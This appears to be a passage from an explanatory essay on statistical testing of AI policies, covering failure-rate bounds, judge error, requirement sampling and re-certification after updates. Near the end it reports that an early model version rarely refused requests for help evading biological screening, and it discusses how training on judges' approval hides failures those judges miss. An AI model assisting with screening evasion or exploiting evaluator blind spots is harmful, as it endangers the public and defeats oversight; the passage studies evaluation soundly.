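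Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if either (1) the old answers cover the region where the new ones lie and the automated judge's error varies smoothly with the embedding, or (2) the automated judge converges to the human one. Their proofs cover convergence and its rate but don't provide a confidence interval. Convergence can be very slow. The part of the error that depends on the number of labels n shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings really vary. If d is 10, halving this part takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

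In practice the correction still helped. Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people prefer GPT-4's answers to those of four small models, using 1,600 human labels for the answers of another small model. The true rate was 75.5%. Their estimates were off by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on how they combined five small automated judges. A correction that ignored the shift was off by 9 to 12 points, and a single large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off by 15. Even a 3-point error, though small for a win rate, is far too large for certifying a failure rate of 1%.

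In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide intervals for best-of-N selection, which can lower the true reward when N is large. They assume a log with one answer per prompt from the original model and a true reward for each answer, such as whether it is correct. The importance weight of a logged answer depends only on its rank, so developers can estimate the weight by sampling and scoring more answers, without the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to it often withhold. The estimator is doubly robust, so it also uses a model that predicts the rewards.

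The 95% intervals have proven coverage only in the limit of many prompts, but the guarantee holds even if the reward predictor is wrong. In simulations with a faulty predictor, the intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time for N = 8 and 94.0% for N = 256. Intervals based on the predictor alone never contained it. Increasing N from 8 to 256 made the intervals almost nine times as wide.

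The developers can also use the log to choose N. Schweisthal and colleagues compute lower bounds on the improvement that hold for all candidate values of N at once, and return to N = 1 if no bound is positive. The developers could not use the learned reward to make this choice, because on school mathematics problems its score for the selected answer kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

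### Sampling requirements as well as trials

A single failure rate combines everything the staff care about, so a serious but rare problem hardly affects it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose testing many separate requirements. Each consists of a way to measure loss, a distribution of test cases and the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might be that the robot blocks stretchers on at most 1% of trips through a crowded hall, however rarely the hall is crowded.

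In the Aligned-PAC framework, the requirements are a random sample from a larger population. To check whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones, the designers fix the model, draw n new requirements and test the model against each on k new cases. They accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement.

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and call a requirement badly violated if its true loss exceeds the threshold by more than m. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with k cases per requirement detects each bad violation with probability at least 1 − exp(−2km²), which is about one half for k = 35 and m = 0.1. If more than a fraction ε of the population of requirements is badly violated, each new requirement fails the test with probability at least ε/2. The chance that all n pass is then at most exp(−nε/2). For ε =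 5% and 95% confidence, 120 requirements are enough, which at 35 cases each makes 4,200 cases.

The test can be wrong about some requirements. Missing half of the bad violations only doubles the number of requirements to test, just as judges who miss half of all failures double the limit on the failure rate. Reducing the margin m adds much more testing. With m = 0.1, a robot that blocks stretchers on 10% of trips does not count as badly violating the 1% requirement. Reducing m to 0.01 raises the number of cases per requirement from 35 to 3,466.

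This certificate covers only the population of requirements that the designers draw from. If nobody would think of writing a requirement about sleeping patients, the population doesn't contain one, and the designers face the missing-feature problem again in another form. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. They also leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it satisfies new ones.

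### When the judges are wrong

Judges are the weak point of all these tests. People can usually tell whether a robot hit someone, but other results are much harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark uses only labels given with strong confidence. Even so, estimated human agreement on the 92 pairs was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. The language model Fable 5 scored 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong version estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more careful judges might agree more often.

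High agreement between reviewers isn't necessarily reassuring when failures are rare. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents ask before acting, two reviewers judged the same 200 actions and agreed on 95.5% of them. Both called almost everything correct, so they would have agreed on 94.6% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17. One reviewer marked no actions as incorrect and the other marked eight, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5% with the first reviewer's labels and 7.1% with the second's.

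The reviewers disagreed partly about what "correct" meant, for example when an agent had substituted a safer action. They agreed much more on whether actions were safe (kappa = 0.79). A precise definition of failure can therefore matter more than extra trials.

If judges mistake good trips for failures, the limit stays valid but becomes harder to achieve. When they wrongly reject 1% of good trips, even a perfect robot has only a 5% chance of 300 clean ones. If judges miss real failures, the limit is too low unless the designers know how often this happens. The designers can measure this by mixing known failures into the test. If the judges catch 45 of 50, they catch at least 80% of such failures with 95% confidence, and the limit from 300 clean trips rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence.

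The planted failures have to be as hard to spot as real ones. They probably aren't if the designers trained the policy on the same judges' approval, because training mainly removes the failures those judges notice. Adding judges doesn't help if they all miss the same things. Two judges who each independently miss half of all failures would together miss a quarter, but if neither can hear that a patient woke up, both will miss every failure of that kind.

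### Rare failures, reused tests and updated policies

A limit of 1% is lenient, since it allows a failure every two days at 50 trips a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trips has only a 3% chance of appearing in a 300-trip test, but would happen almost twice a year at that rate of use. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million trials, the designers would need about 3 million trials without one, which would take 50,000 hours to judge at a minute each. They can test dangerous situations more often than they occur, as in Aligned-PAC, but only those they can anticipate and stage.

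Reusing a test also weakens it. If the designers have a fixed list of 20 policies, they can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which requires about 600 clean trials per policy instead of 300. But if they correct the failures a test reveals and run the same cases again, a clean result may mean only that they fixed those cases. The final test therefore needs cases that had no influence on the policy, like the held-out data in a Seldonian algorithm.

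The designers can also split one error budget across a series of updates. They can test the kth policy on new cases with a permitted error of 5%/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to no more than 5% however many updates there are. The tenth policy would then need 766 clean trials, which is practical for a policy that changes once a year but probably not for one that changes every week.

Without a new test, the old certificate may be weak evidence about an updated policy. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how much behaviour can vary between versions of the same language model. SecureBio tested versions with different safeguards on requests for help with evading biological screening. An early version without the external filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that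 refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards always refused. The repeat test shows that the update worked on this benchmark, but testing with new requests would give better evidence of how the model responds outside it.

A certificate carries over to an updated policy if the update limits how much more probable any result can become. If the update at most doubles the probability of every possible result, the failure rate can at most double, so a limit of 1% becomes 2%. For a policy that takes many actions in a row, the designers would have to apply this condition to the whole sequence, because the changes in probability multiply across actions, as importance weights do. If an update can double the probability of each of 20 actions, the old certificate no longer limits the failure rate.
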